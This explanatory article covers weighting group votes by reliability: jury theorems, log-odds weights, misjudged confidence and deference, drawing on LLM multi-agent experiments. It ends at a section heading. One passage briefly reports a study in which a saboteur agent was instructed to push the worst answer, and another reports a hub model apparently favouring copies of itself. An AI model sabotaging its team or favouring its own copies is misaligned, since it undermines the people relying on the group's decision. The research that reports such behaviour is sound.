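# Weighting by reliability in group decisions: how deference to less reliable inputs lowers accuracy in human, AI-assisted and multi-agent systems

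## How a group uses reliability to weigh its inputs

Groups making a decision often give more weight to the members they believe are more reliable. A hospital board may give more weight to its senior radiologist's opinion, and a software system that puts one question to several AI models may weight each answer by the model's reported confidence. Weighting makes a group's decisions more accurate when the group is right about who is reliable, but it can make them less accurate than a plain vote when the group is wrong or when most members rely on the same source. Research on this problem began with an eighteenth-century theorem about juries, moved into the psychology of small groups, and now includes experiments with teams of AI language models.

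### Seven agents and one claim

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, built a small fact-checking team out of language models. The team receives a claim, for instance that flushing a toilet with the lid open can release pathogens into the air. Six agents each return a verdict (true or false), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short justification. A seventh agent, the hub, reads the six reports and gives a verdict and a confidence of its own. A fixed formula then combines all seven:

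s = [α·p_h·y_h + (1 − α)·Σ p_j·y_j] / [α·p_h + (1 − α)·Σ p_j]

Here y is 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", p is the stated confidence, h marks the hub, and j runs over the other six members. The share of total confidence placed in "false" is s, and the team answers "false" if s is at least one half. The hub's weight is set by α. At α = 0.5 the hub counts as much as an equally confident member, and at 0.75 it counts three times as much.

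Suppose four of the six agents answer "true" at a confidence of 0.6, the other two answer "false" at 0.9, and the hub also answers "false" at 0.9. A head count gives "true", four to three. The formula gives "false", with s at 0.53 when α is 0.5 and at 0.65 when α is 0.75. Overruling the majority in this way is an improvement only if agents that report 0.9 are right more often than agents that report 0.6, and by enough to justify outvoting them.

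Each verdict in this example is an *input*, meaning an answer, vote or estimate that one member, human or artificial, contributes to the decision. A member's *reliability* is the probability that its input is correct on the kind of question at hand, and it can vary from one kind to another. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small language models on 1,560 questions. The model that ranked sixth overall, with 41% correct, ranked first on school mathematics, with 74%.

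A group does not observe its members' reliability directly. It relies on *stated reliability*, which is what it hears or assumes about a member from a confidence figure, a title, a label or a track record. In the fact-checking team this is the number p, and Han and colleagues concede that it may partly reflect an assertive style. Human groups have the same difficulty with other signals. In their review of the psychology, *Making better decisions in groups*, Bang and Frith (2017) list rank, seniority and experience as the signs people use to infer that someone is worth listening to.

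The *weight* of an input is how much it counts in the decision. In an *equal vote*, every member has the same weight. Other rules fix part of the weight in advance. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), three language models answer yes-or-no questions, and the system multiplies each model's stated confidence by a priority of 6, 3 or 2. At equal confidence, the model with priority 6 outweighs the other two together, so they can change the result only when it is less confident than they are. If the group knows each member's reliability p and the members err independently, the best weight is the *log-odds weight*, log(p/(1 − p)).

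*Deference* occurs when, before the answers are counted, a member adopts or moves towards the answer of another member it believes to be more reliable. The hub can defer because it reads the six reports before giving its verdict. A report can therefore influence the team's decision twice, once when the hub reads it and once through the formula. A *harmful revision* is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one caused by deference.

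*Calibration* is how closely a member's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated member who says "70%" is right 70% of the time. Bang and Frith distinguish this from *resolution*, the degree to which a member is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A member can have good resolution but poor calibration, for example if it says 95% when it is right 75% of the time and 80% when it is right 55% of the time.

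### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for counting votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its conditions. The group decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct whatever the group does. All members have the same reliability, above one half, and are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability of a correct decision rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

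If a group has three independent members, each with a reliability of 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for each member alone. With five such members the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with seven, 87.4%. When each member's reliability is below one half, the majority is less accurate than a single member. For example, the majority of three members at 0.4 is right only 35.2% of the time.

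For weighting, group members are *independent* if, given the right answer, one member's error doesn't help predict another's. A secret ballot does not guarantee this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, votes that have no effect on one another can still share causes, such as the same misleading witness or the same training. Members also lose independence when they copy one another. In both cases they make *correlated errors*, which tend to fall on the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Language models are prone to such errors. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) lists shared pretraining, anchoring by the prompt and interaction between agents as reasons why many of them settle on the same wrong answer with similar reasoning.

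Treating members as independent once their shared circumstances are fixed does not rescue the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some circumstances, such as a convincing liar in the witness box, make most members more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger group then does worse. Suppose members are right 80% of the time on five questions out of six and 20% of the time on the sixth, which is misleading. Their overall reliability is still 0.7, but three of them voting by majority are right 76.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% if they were fully independent. No group, however large, can exceed 83.3%, the share of questions that are not misleading.

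The theorem also assumes that all members are equally good. If they are not, adding weaker members lowers the average quality of the votes but also gives the group more chances to outvote a single error. Either effect can be larger, so weighting becomes relevant, and it becomes necessary to specify what the group's accuracy is being compared with.

### Four yardsticks

In *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Romaniega Sancho (2021) considers a panel of five independent members, two with a reliability of 0.9 and three with 0.6. The table compares that panel with the nine language models of Rozza and colleagues. The panel's average and the last figure given for it can be calculated from its members' five reliabilities.

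| Yardstick | What it measures | Five-member panel, calculated | Nine language models, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | Expected accuracy of one member picked at random | 72% | 48.1% |
| Equal vote | Accuracy of the majority when all count the same | 87.7% | 63.0% |
| Best member | Accuracy of the member that does best alone | 90% | 75.0% |
| Ideal selection | Share of questions on which at least one member is right | 99.9% | about 94% |

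In both groups, the equal vote is more accurate than the average member but less accurate than the best one. A weighted vote can be more accurate than both the equal vote and the best member. When Romaniega Sancho gives each of the two strong members three times the weight of a weak one, the panel reaches 92.7% accuracy, because the weak members' votes affect the result only when the strong members disagree.

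Whether a group did worse depends on what it is compared with. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four language models discussed questions for four rounds and then voted. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the team that did not know who its expert was answered 28% correctly. A majority vote without discussion scored 14%, the best single model 29%, and ideal selection 47.5%. The team therefore scored twice as high as the vote, one percentage point below its best member and, in relative terms, 41% below the ideal, which is the paper's headline figure. The paper also uses two terms from organisational psychology, *weak synergy* for when a team beats its average member and *strong synergy* for when it at least matches its best.

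As a benchmark for a group, the average member is a low bar but a useful minimum. *AgentFugue* (2026), which describes several ways of combining agents' answers, holds that a method that can't beat the average agent is failing to exploit the team. The best member is usually known only afterwards, and a group that has to guess will sometimes guess wrong. The best member is also easy to confuse with the most confident one, whose answer *AgentFugue* adopts by default under the name "Best-of-N".

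Ideal selection is the most misleading of the four, because a correct answer somewhere in the group need not reflect any knowledge. If seven people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least one will be correct 99.2% of the time. With four options, as in most of the questions that Rozza and colleagues used, at least one of nine random guessers would be correct 92.5% of the time. No rule that chooses among the nine answers can exceed their 94%, but that figure gives little idea of how close a real rule could come.

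### How a group misjudges reliability

A group can misjudge the level of its members' reliability without harming its decisions. If every agent in the fact-checking team overstated its confidence by the same factor, the shares in the formula would not change, and neither would the verdict. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small test in which stated confidence helped, though it was not shown to be calibrated. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt from one OpenAI model, and weighting them by the model's own confidence beat a plain majority vote. They attribute the gain to how the confidence scores ranked the answers. Misjudging the level does harm when the errors are uneven, so that one member's inflated figure outweighs the rest, or when somebody acts on the group's overall confidence. The weighted rule of Rozza and colleagues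 was right on 76.9% of questions, but its average confidence was 99.1%.

Misjudging the ranking is usually worse, because it gives the most weight to the wrong member. Bang and Frith describe people mistaking the most talkative person for the expert, and less competent members overrating themselves. Something similar may happen among models. In one team that Han and colleagues tested, the hub was GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and it received reports from copies of itself and from the stronger GPT-4o. The hub's final verdict agreed with the copies 81% of the time and with GPT-4o 69% of the time, although the copies were right less often (73% against 77%). Han and colleagues see this as the hub's bias towards its own model. That is plausible, but copies of one model tend to give the same answer anyway, so the agreement does not show how much weight the hub gave them.

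Another mistake is to treat correlated errors as independent. Suppose three members, each with a reliability of 0.7, agree on a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. If they err independently, their shared answer is right with probability 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or 92.7%. If they are copies of one another, the probability is 70%. The group can't distinguish these cases from the votes alone. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), on language models that act as judges, similarly notes that a common measure of disagreement is zero for a unanimous panel whether the panel is right or wrong. Independence is not a safe default, because the nine models studied by Rozza and colleagues agreed on wrong answers more often than independence predicts.

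Finally, a group may give too little weight to a member who is in fact better. Bang and Frith call this *equality bias* because small groups tend to treat everyone as equally able, perhaps to avoid conflict or spread responsibility. Pappu and colleagues found a version of it in language models. They gave one agent expert information for ranking survival equipment after a crash on the moon and told the other agents who the expert was. The others kept proposing positions halfway between the expert's ranking and their own, and the more they compromised, the further the team fell behind its expert.

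Giving an expert too little weight is the opposite error to over-deference, and correcting one can worsen the other. Telling a team to follow whoever is labeled "expert" helps when the label is true, but gives an unreliable member control of the decision when it is false. Pappu and colleagues also put a saboteur in some teams, with instructions to push the worst possible ranking, and the results barely suffered. They suspect that the averaging that wastes an expert's knowledge also dilutes a saboteur's influence. This is plausible, but the teams with a saboteur had no expert, so the experiment did not measure both effects in the same team.

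### What theory, experiments and records can show

The mathematical results rest on assumptions about reliability and the dependence between errors. A proof can't establish that a given group meets those assumptions, and Romaniega Sancho considers it impractical, perhaps impossible, to check by measuring every voter's competence. He instead asks how likely the theorem's conclusion is to hold when competence is unknown. If the uncertainty about each independent voter's competence centres on a 50% chance of being right, the probability that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows is zero.

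Experiments give the best evidence on cause and effect because they can keep the answers fixed and change only what the group hears about its members. But they cover a narrow range of conditions. Han and colleagues used seven agents, true-or-false claims and models that were already old in 2026, which they chose because the models' training ended before the claims appeared. With GPT-3.5, the hub was right 67% of the time at α = 0, 80% at α = 0.75 and 75% at α = 1, where the formula ignores the other six agents. Han and colleagues give the standard errors only as below 0.09, so the last two figures may not really differ. They expect the pattern to hold for stronger models, which they did not test.

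Records of real decisions involve stakes and experienced members that experiments lack, but hospitals and forecasting firms don't assign influence at random. If a senior doctor sees harder cases than her colleagues, her record will understate her reliability. Records also allow scoring only when the truth eventually becomes known, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for some decisions it may never be.

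## What the mathematics says when reliability is misjudged

### Where the log-odds weight comes from

The log-odds weight, log(p/(1 − p)), follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a group must answer a yes-or-no question and the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes. A member with reliability p votes "yes" with probability p if "yes" is correct, and with probability 1 − p if "no" is correct. A "yes" from this member therefore multiplies the odds of "yes" by p/(1 − p), and a "no" divides them by the same number. A member with reliability 0.9 changes the odds by a factor of 9, and one with reliability 0.6 by a factor of 1.5.

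If the members err independently, the group can apply these factors one after another:

odds of "yes" = (product of p/(1 − p) over the "yes" voters) / (product of p/(1 − p) over the "no" voters)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each "yes" adds log(p/(1 − p)) to a total, each "no" subtracts it, and "yes" is the more probable answer if the total is above zero. This is a weighted vote in which a member with p = 0.5 has zero weight and a member with p below 0.5 has negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

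This rule picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes, so no other rule is right more often. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, proved this for groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the same weights for cases where choices are independent and both answers are equally likely at the outset.

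If the starting odds are uneven, the group only has to add their logarithm to the total. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption.

### A panel of five, weighted correctly

In Romaniega Sancho's panel, introduced above, members A and B each have a reliability of 0.9, and members C, D and E each have 0.6. The log-odds weight is 2.20 each for A and B and 0.41 each for the others. C, D and E have a combined weight of 1.22, so they affect the decision only when A and B disagree, and the majority of the three then decides.

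A and B are both right on 81% of questions. They disagree on 18%, and the majority of the other three is right on 64.8% of those. The group's accuracy is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648, or 92.7%.

Weights affect a group's decisions only by determining its *winning coalitions*, the sets of members who can settle the outcome by voting together. Giving A and B two votes each and the others one each produces the same winning coalitions as the log-odds weights, and so the same decisions. Romaniega Sancho's ratio of three to one does too.

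An equal vote differs from the correctly weighted vote only when A and B agree on one answer and C, D and E agree on the other. The odds are then 24 to 1 that A and B are right (81 divided by 1.5³), but the equal vote picks the answer given by C, D and E. This split occurs with A and B right on 5.2% of all questions, and with C, D and E right on 0.2%. The equal vote's accuracy is therefore 87.7%, about 5 percentage points below that of the correctly weighted vote.

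### Overstating a weak member

Now suppose the group judges everyone's reliability correctly except E's. E's stated reliability is too high, but E is still right only 60% of the time. The table gives the weight the group assigns to E, a set of whole-number votes that produces the same winning coalitions, and the group's actual accuracy.

| Stated reliability of E | Weight of E | Equivalent votes for A, B, C, D, E | Group accuracy |
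|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.41 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 92.7% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 91.8% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 91.8% |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 3 | 86.8% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 71.6% |
| 0.995 | 5.29 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 60.0% |

When E's reliability is estimated at 0.9, E counts as much as A or B, and C and D no longer have any influence. Accuracy falls only slightly because A and B still prevail when they agree. When they disagree, E decides the outcome and is right 60% of the time, whereas a majority vote of C, D and E would be right 64.8% of the time. Raising the estimate to 0.95 increases E's weight by a third but changes no decisions, since A and B together (4.39) still outweigh C, D and E (3.76).

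When E's reliability is estimated at 0.98, the three weak members have a combined weight of 4.70 and can overrule A and B. An equal vote makes the same mistake, but the weighted vote also loses a little accuracy by letting E settle disagreements, so it is now less accurate than the equal vote. At 0.99, E needs only one ally to outvote the other three members. At 0.995, E outweighs the other four combined (5.29 against 5.21), so the group is exactly as accurate as E, one of its worst members.

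Accuracy changes only when E's stated reliability passes 0.692, 0.973, 0.988 or 0.9945. Any value between 0.5 and 0.692 causes no loss. Most of the loss occurs within about two percentage points at the top of the scale, where a small difference in reliability has a large effect on the odds. A reliability of 0.97 means odds of about 32 to 1, and 0.995 means 199 to 1.

The group would not notice the problem from its own calculations. If it believes that E is right 99% of the time, it will calculate its accuracy as 99.1%, when the true figure is 71.6%.

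### Understating a strong member

Suppose instead that the group rates E correctly but wrongly rates B at 0.6. A's weight of 2.20 now exceeds the other four members' combined 1.62, so A decides alone and the group is right 90% of the time, a drop of 2.7 percentage points. Smaller errors about B don't lower accuracy, because any rating between about 0.86 and 0.93 leaves the decisions unchanged.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, prove that when the true reliabilities stay fixed and the estimates change, accuracy always stays constant within certain ranges of estimates and changes suddenly between them. Accuracy is highest in the range that contains the true values. The sudden changes occur because a group of a given size has only a limited number of distinct voting rules, however finely it adjusts the weights. For groups of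 fewer than six, *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* covers every potentially optimal rule with four classes, including following a single expert and simple majority.

A small error is therefore usually harmless, but even a tiny one can lower accuracy if the true reliabilities lie at the edge of a plateau. The running example in Bai and colleagues, a panel with reliabilities of 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6, is close to an edge. With correct weights, the 0.6 member has no influence, and the majority of the other three is right 84.5% of the time. If the group puts the weakest member's reliability at 0.65, that member and the 0.8 member can outvote the other two, and accuracy falls to 83.9%.

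Bai and colleagues also see signs in their numerical results that overestimating a member's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. They do not prove this, but they recommend erring on the low side. The extreme cases suggest why it often holds. If the group underestimates one member so badly that their weight is zero, the remaining weights are still correct, and the group does as well as it could without that member. If the group overestimates the member badly enough, that member decides alone. For E in the panel of five, group accuracy is 91.8% in the first case and 60% in the second.

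Understating reliability can do more harm than overstating it when one member is far better than everyone else, so the advice to err on the low side is bad advice in that case. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, consider a panel with reliabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, in which the correct weights already let the 0.9 member decide alone. Overstating that member's reliability therefore changes no decisions, while ignoring the member lowers the panel's best possible accuracy from 90% to 72%.

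### When estimates are right on average

A group that misjudges every member slightly, some too high and others too low, is better off than the E example suggests. Bai and colleagues prove two results about such groups. Both assume that the estimates are right on average. Among members rated at 0.7, for example, the true reliabilities may vary, but their mean is 0.7. Both also assume that these variations are independent across members, as are the votes.

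Their first result, "Stability of Correctness", is that the group's expected accuracy equals the accuracy it calculates from its own estimates, however much members' true reliability varies around those estimates. The estimates determine which coalitions win, and once those are fixed, the group's accuracy rises in a straight line with each member's true reliability. Members who are better than their rating therefore compensate exactly for those who are worse.

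The other result, "Stability of Optimality", limits how much accuracy the group loses by not knowing the true reliabilities. If p̂ is a member's estimated reliability, δ is the largest possible error in that estimate, and ω is the accuracy that the group calculates for itself, then

expected loss ≤ ½ · (1 − ω) · Σ δ/(1 − p̂)

where the sum runs over all members. Take the panel rated at 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6, with errors of at most 0.05 in either direction. The four terms of the sum are 0.25, 0.20, 0.167 and 0.125, which add up to 0.742. Since ω is 0.845, the expected loss is at most 0.0775 × 0.742, or about 5.7 percentage points. A sharper but less readable version of the bound gives 5.0. These are ceilings, and in the simulations of Bai and colleagues the actual loss tended to be close to zero. It also changed little as they added more members of the same kind, so a larger group would not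 necessarily gain less from knowing who is reliable.

Because the denominator is 1 − p̂, the same error adds more to the bound as p̂ approaches 1, which is also why E became dangerous near certainty. An error of 0.05 contributes eight times as much for a member rated at 0.95 as for one rated at 0.6.

Neither theorem covers a group that consistently rates members whose reliability is 0.6 at 0.99. Bai and colleagues expect any remaining bias to be fairly small when an estimation method has enough data, and they leave biased estimates to future work. That expectation is reasonable when reliability is estimated from long track records, but much less so when members report their own confidence. Romaniega Sancho describes overconfidence as the standard finding of experiments that compare people's confidence with their knowledge.

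Overconfidence that all members share equally need not change a decision, as in the fact-checking team described earlier. With log-odds weights, the decision stays the same if every member multiplies its log-odds by the same number. Suppose everyone in the panel of five doubles them, so that the 0.9 members claim 0.988 and the 0.6 members claim 0.692. The group is still right 92.7% of the time, but it calculates its accuracy as 99.4%.

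### Weights learned from a finite record

Track records avoid self-report, but they are often short. Berend and Kontorovich first assume that the group knows every member's reliability. They define the committee's potential as Φ = Σ (p − ½) · log(p/(1 − p)) and prove that the correctly weighted vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−Φ/2). For the panel of five, Φ is 1.88, and 94% of it comes from A and B. This gives an error bound of 39%, far above the true error of 7.3%. The bound is more informative for large committees, where it shows that the error shrinks exponentially as the potential grows.

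When the group has only a record of k correct answers out of m for each member, no rule is best for every possible set of reliabilities. Berend and Kontorovich compare three ways of turning the record into a weight:

- The cautious rule uses k/m − ½, which keeps every weight between −½ and ½.
- The plug-in rule treats k/m as the true reliability and uses its log-odds, log(k/(m − k)).
- The Bayesian rule begins with an assumption about how reliability varies among members and updates it with the record. If every reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the weight is log((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)).

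| Record | Cautious | Plug-in | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.50 | infinite | 1.79 |

The plug-in rule gives infinite weight to a member with a perfect record, which is a serious defect when records are short. A member with a reliability of 0.6 has a 7.8% chance of answering five out of five questions correctly, so in the panel of five there is a 21.6% chance that at least one of C, D and E has a perfect record. In 3.6% of cases, at least one of them has a perfect record while neither A nor B does, and the rule then gives control of the decision to less reliable members.

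A raw record can also break the premise of Bai and colleagues without any dishonesty or overconfidence. For any given member, k/m is right on average over many possible records. Among members with a perfect record, however, it is too high on average, because some of them were lucky. If reliabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, members with five correct answers out of five have an average reliability of 0.857. The log-odds of that average, log(0.857/0.143), is 1.79, which is the weight in the Bayesian column. The Bayesian rule is thus the log-odds rule applied to an estimate that satisfies the premise, provided the starting assumption about the members is correct.

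Berend and Kontorovich prove that the Bayesian rule is the most accurate one under that starting assumption, although they could not calculate how accurate it is. For the plug-in rule, they give a test that requires only the group's records. The group computes exp(−Φ/2) from the observed frequencies and relies on the weights only if the result is at most half of Σ 1/√m. The probability of passing this test and then deciding wrongly is at most Σ 1/√m. Five members would need 10,000 past questions each to bring this bound down to 5%, and a panel like the one above would normally fail the test even then, because its potential is too low.

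Their simulations, which used five members and averaged over 100,000 trials, give a better idea of how much data is enough in practice. In one experiment, they chose the reliabilities to make the cautious rule perform as far below the optimum as possible, and the plug-in rule outperformed it once each member had a record of about 13 questions. In another, they drew the reliabilities at random from 0 to 1, and the plug-in rule needed about 60 questions to outperform the cautious one. The Bayesian rule was the best throughout this second experiment, which was guaranteed because its starting assumption matched the way the members were drawn.

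The cautious rule loses little accuracy even when the group knows the true reliabilities. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that weighting by p − ½ instead of the log-odds lowers accuracy by at most one sixteenth, or 6.25 percentage points. In the panel of five, accuracy stays the same because weights of 0.4 and 0.1 create the same winning coalitions as 2.20 and 0.41.

### When the judge of reliability is fallible

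A group may have no answer key against which to check its members' records. Abramowitz and Mattei model a judge who rates each member by how often the two of them can be expected to agree. If the judge's own reliability is q, a member with reliability p will appear to have a reliability of

q·p + (1 − q)·(1 − p)

because the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. A judge at 0.6 therefore sees a 0.9 member as 0.58 and a 0.6 member as 0.52. The judge, unaware of its own mistakes, then applies the log-odds formula to these figures.

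In their five-member panel, with reliabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the judge would need a reliability above 0.962, higher than any member's, to reproduce the optimal rule. But with a judge at 0.6, the group is still right 89.8% of the time, compared with 90% under the optimal rule and 82% under an equal vote. This judge's weights are much too small, but shrinking all the weights by the same factor changes no decisions. The proportions between them also change slightly, which lets the other four members overrule the best one if they are unanimous.

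This resilience arises because a judge who is better than chance pulls every estimate towards 0.5 without changing the ranking. Near 0.5, the log-odds are almost proportional to p − ½, so a mediocre judge is in effect applying the cautious rule. A judge who is worse than chance reverses the ranking. A judge at 0.4 gives every weight the opposite sign from a judge at 0.6, and the group's accuracy falls from 89.8% to 10.2%.

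The model can understate the harm from misjudging reliability because it assumes the judge makes the same type of error about every member. A judge who misjudges only one member, as the group did with E, can reduce accuracy far more, even when right about everyone else.

Using several judges can correct their individual errors. Abramowitz and Mattei average the log-odds scores that the judges give each member, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. If A's true reliability is 0.9 (odds of 9), and one judge puts it at 0.75 (odds of 3) and another at 0.964 (odds of 27), the geometric mean is 9 and A gets the correct weight. Errors cancel this way only when some judges overestimate a member and others underestimate them, but in the paper's model any imperfect judge underestimates every member who is better than chance. Averaging such judges' scores can still produce the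 right winning coalitions, but it can't recover the exact weights.

A single judge who is almost certain about one member can also dominate the average, since log-odds scores have no upper limit. In simulations with ten judges and five members, Abramowitz and Mattei made each judge's scores sum to one, which lowered accuracy very little. Forbidding negative scores lowered it more, because the group could no longer treat a consistently wrong member's answer as evidence for the opposite answer.

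### Keeping weights within bounds

Capping each member's weight protects a group against errors like the one it made about E. Suppose no member of the panel of five may have more than three times the weight of a member with reliability 0.6. With correct estimates, A and B have a weight of 3, the others have a weight of 1, and accuracy is still 92.7%. If E's stated reliability is 0.99, E also gets a weight of 3, and the group is right 91.8% of the time, compared with 71.6% without the cap.

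If E is right 99% of the time, the limit lowers the group's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. If E's reliability must be either 0.99 or 0.6, the group should remove the limit only when it is more than 98.5% sure that the figure is 0.99. Few groups have that much evidence about a member, and the member's own stated confidence does not provide it.

Manfredi (2026), in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, proposes a voting procedure with bounded weights. Participants write and review quiz questions on the issue, take a short test made up of other people's questions, and receive a weight based on their score. The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised version in which the weight depends directly on reliability. Score each correct vote as +1 and each wrong vote as −1, so that a member with reliability p contributes 2p − 1 on average. If weights average 1 across members,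 the mean weighted contribution is

mean of (2p − 1) + covariance of the weight with (2p − 1)

The covariance is positive whenever the weights sometimes rise and never fall as reliability increases. In the panel of five, a three-to-one ratio raises the mean from 0.44 to 0.60.

A higher mean does not guarantee a more accurate group. In a group of four members with a reliability of 0.7 and one with 0.75, giving the last member nine times the weight of each of the others raises the mean from 0.42 to 0.47. These weights are bounded and favour the best member, but that member now decides alone, so accuracy falls from 85.0% under an equal vote to 75%. Manfredi acknowledges this gap and adds the condition that the mean must grow by a larger proportion than the standard deviation. Even then, the conclusion relies on a normal approximation that suits large groups.

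The evidence for higher accuracy comes from numerical calculations for 501 independent voters. The gains were greatest when average reliability was close to one half and varied considerably between voters. When most voters were already fairly reliable, an equal vote left little room for improvement.

The protection a bound provides depends on where it is set. One of Manfredi's formulas replaces the log-odds with log((s + 0.01)/(1 − s + 0.01)), where s is the test score, so a perfect score gives a weight of 4.6 instead of infinity. In the panel of five, if the other members' scores match their true reliabilities, this barely prevents a perfect-scoring E from deciding alone. E would still need only one other member to agree, and accuracy would be 71.6%.

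A bound on the weights can also be too tight. Romaniega Sancho studies weights that run from 1 to a maximum W and contain random errors. He proves that the accuracy of a growing group of independent voters will almost surely approach 100%, even if most of them are worse than chance, as long as some are better. The proof requires the weights to rise steeply enough with reliability and W to be large, both in absolute terms and relative to the errors. For example, if four voters in five are right 40% of the time and the fifth is right 60% of the time, a large group will almost always be wrong when the better voters have three times the weight of the others, and almost always right when they have more than four times the weight.

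## Models of groups whose members defer to one another

The calculations so far assumed that members answer independently, so a group could err only in choosing the weights. When members defer to one another, their answers change before the group combines them. This can lower the group's accuracy even when every member knows exactly how reliable the others are.

### A quiz team and its captain

In *Wise Groups and Humble Persons*, Skipper imagines a quiz show in which each team has a captain and 98 ordinary members. The captain answers a yes-or-no question, the other members see that answer before writing down their own, and the team gives the majority's answer. Captains are right 80% of the time and ordinary members 60%, and everybody knows these rates.

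The members of one team, the Humbleteers, vote for whichever answer they consider more likely after seeing their captain's answer. Because the captain is more reliable than any of them, they all vote with the captain, and the team is right 80% of the time. A rival team, the Intransigents, ignores its captain and is right about 98% of the time. A typical Humbleteer votes correctly more often than a typical Intransigent (80% against 60%), but all 99 of the Humbleteers' votes depend on the captain's judgment alone.

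Following the captain is sometimes the better policy. If the captain is right 90% of the time and the other members 55%, the Humbleteers are right 90% of the time and the Intransigents about 86%. If the other members are right 55% of the time, the two policies do equally well when the captain is right about 86% of the time. If the captain is right 80% of the time, they do equally well when the other members are right about 54% of the time.

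A team that knows these figures could do better than either policy by collecting independent answers and weighting them. When the captain is right 90% of the time and the others 55%, log-odds weighting gives the captain's vote about eleven times the weight of any other member's, and the team is right about 93% of the time. If the captain's rating is wrong and the captain is also right only 55% of the time, the same weights make the team right about 74% of the time, compared with 84% for an equal vote and 55% for a team that copies its captain.

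### Partial copying and an overrated captain

Most groups fall between the Humbleteers and the Intransigents. Suppose each ordinary member copies the captain with probability c and otherwise gives an independent answer, which is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that the team overrates its captain, whose stated reliability is 80% but who is right only 60% of the time.

The probability r that a member votes correctly is c + (1 − c) × 0.6 if the captain is right and (1 − c) × 0.6 if the captain is wrong. Given the captain's answer, the 98 votes are independent, so the number of correct ones has a mean of 98r and a standard deviation of √(98r(1 − r)). To decide correctly, the team needs at least 49 of them if the captain is right and 50 if the captain is wrong. A normal curve gives the approximate probability of reaching that number.

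When c is 0.1, r is 0.64 if the captain is right, giving a mean of 62.7 and a standard deviation of 4.75. The cut-off, 48.5 after the usual correction for whole numbers, is 2.99 standard deviations below the mean, so the team is right 99.9% of the time. If the captain is wrong, r is 0.54, giving a mean of 52.9 and a standard deviation of 4.93. The cut-off is then 49.5, which is 0.69 standard deviations below the mean, so the team is right 75.6% of the time. The team's overall accuracy is 0.6 × 99.9% + 0.4 × 75.6%, or about 90%.

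| Probability of copying | Team right when captain is wrong | Overall accuracy, captain really at 60% | Overall accuracy, captain really at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 72% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 62% | 81% |
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |

The last column separates the effect of copying from the effect of the false rating. At c = 0.2, copying a captain who deserves the rating lowers the team's accuracy by 12 percentage points, and the false rating lowers it by another 14. Without copying, the false rating makes almost no difference, because the captain has only one of the 99 votes.

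The team's loss of accuracy would not show up in its members' individual records. If the captain is actually right 60% of the time, so is each member, however often they copy. If the captain is right 80% of the time, copying with probability 0.3 raises each member's accuracy from 60% to 66% but lowers the team's from 98% to 81%.

Accuracy drops steeply between c = 0.1 and c = 0.2 because that range contains a threshold. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, prove that a large enough group will almost certainly find the right answer, however bad its leader, if members copy the leader with a probability below

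Δ/(1 + Δ)

where Δ is the average member's probability of choosing the right answer minus that of choosing the strongest wrong one. For members at 60%, Δ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the threshold is one sixth. Above it, fewer than half the members vote correctly when the leader is wrong, so a larger group only follows the error more reliably. The proof allows members to differ in reliability and some to be worse than chance.

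Even copying below the threshold increases the number of members a group needs to reach a given accuracy. Karge and colleagues derive two guarantees, the simpler of which shows that 150 independent members with 60% accuracy are enough for the group to be 95% accurate on a yes-or-no question. If the members copy a leader with probability 0.1, the same guarantee requires about 940. Fewer may be enough in practice, since both figures allow for the worst case.

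### Why a better leader can be worse for the group

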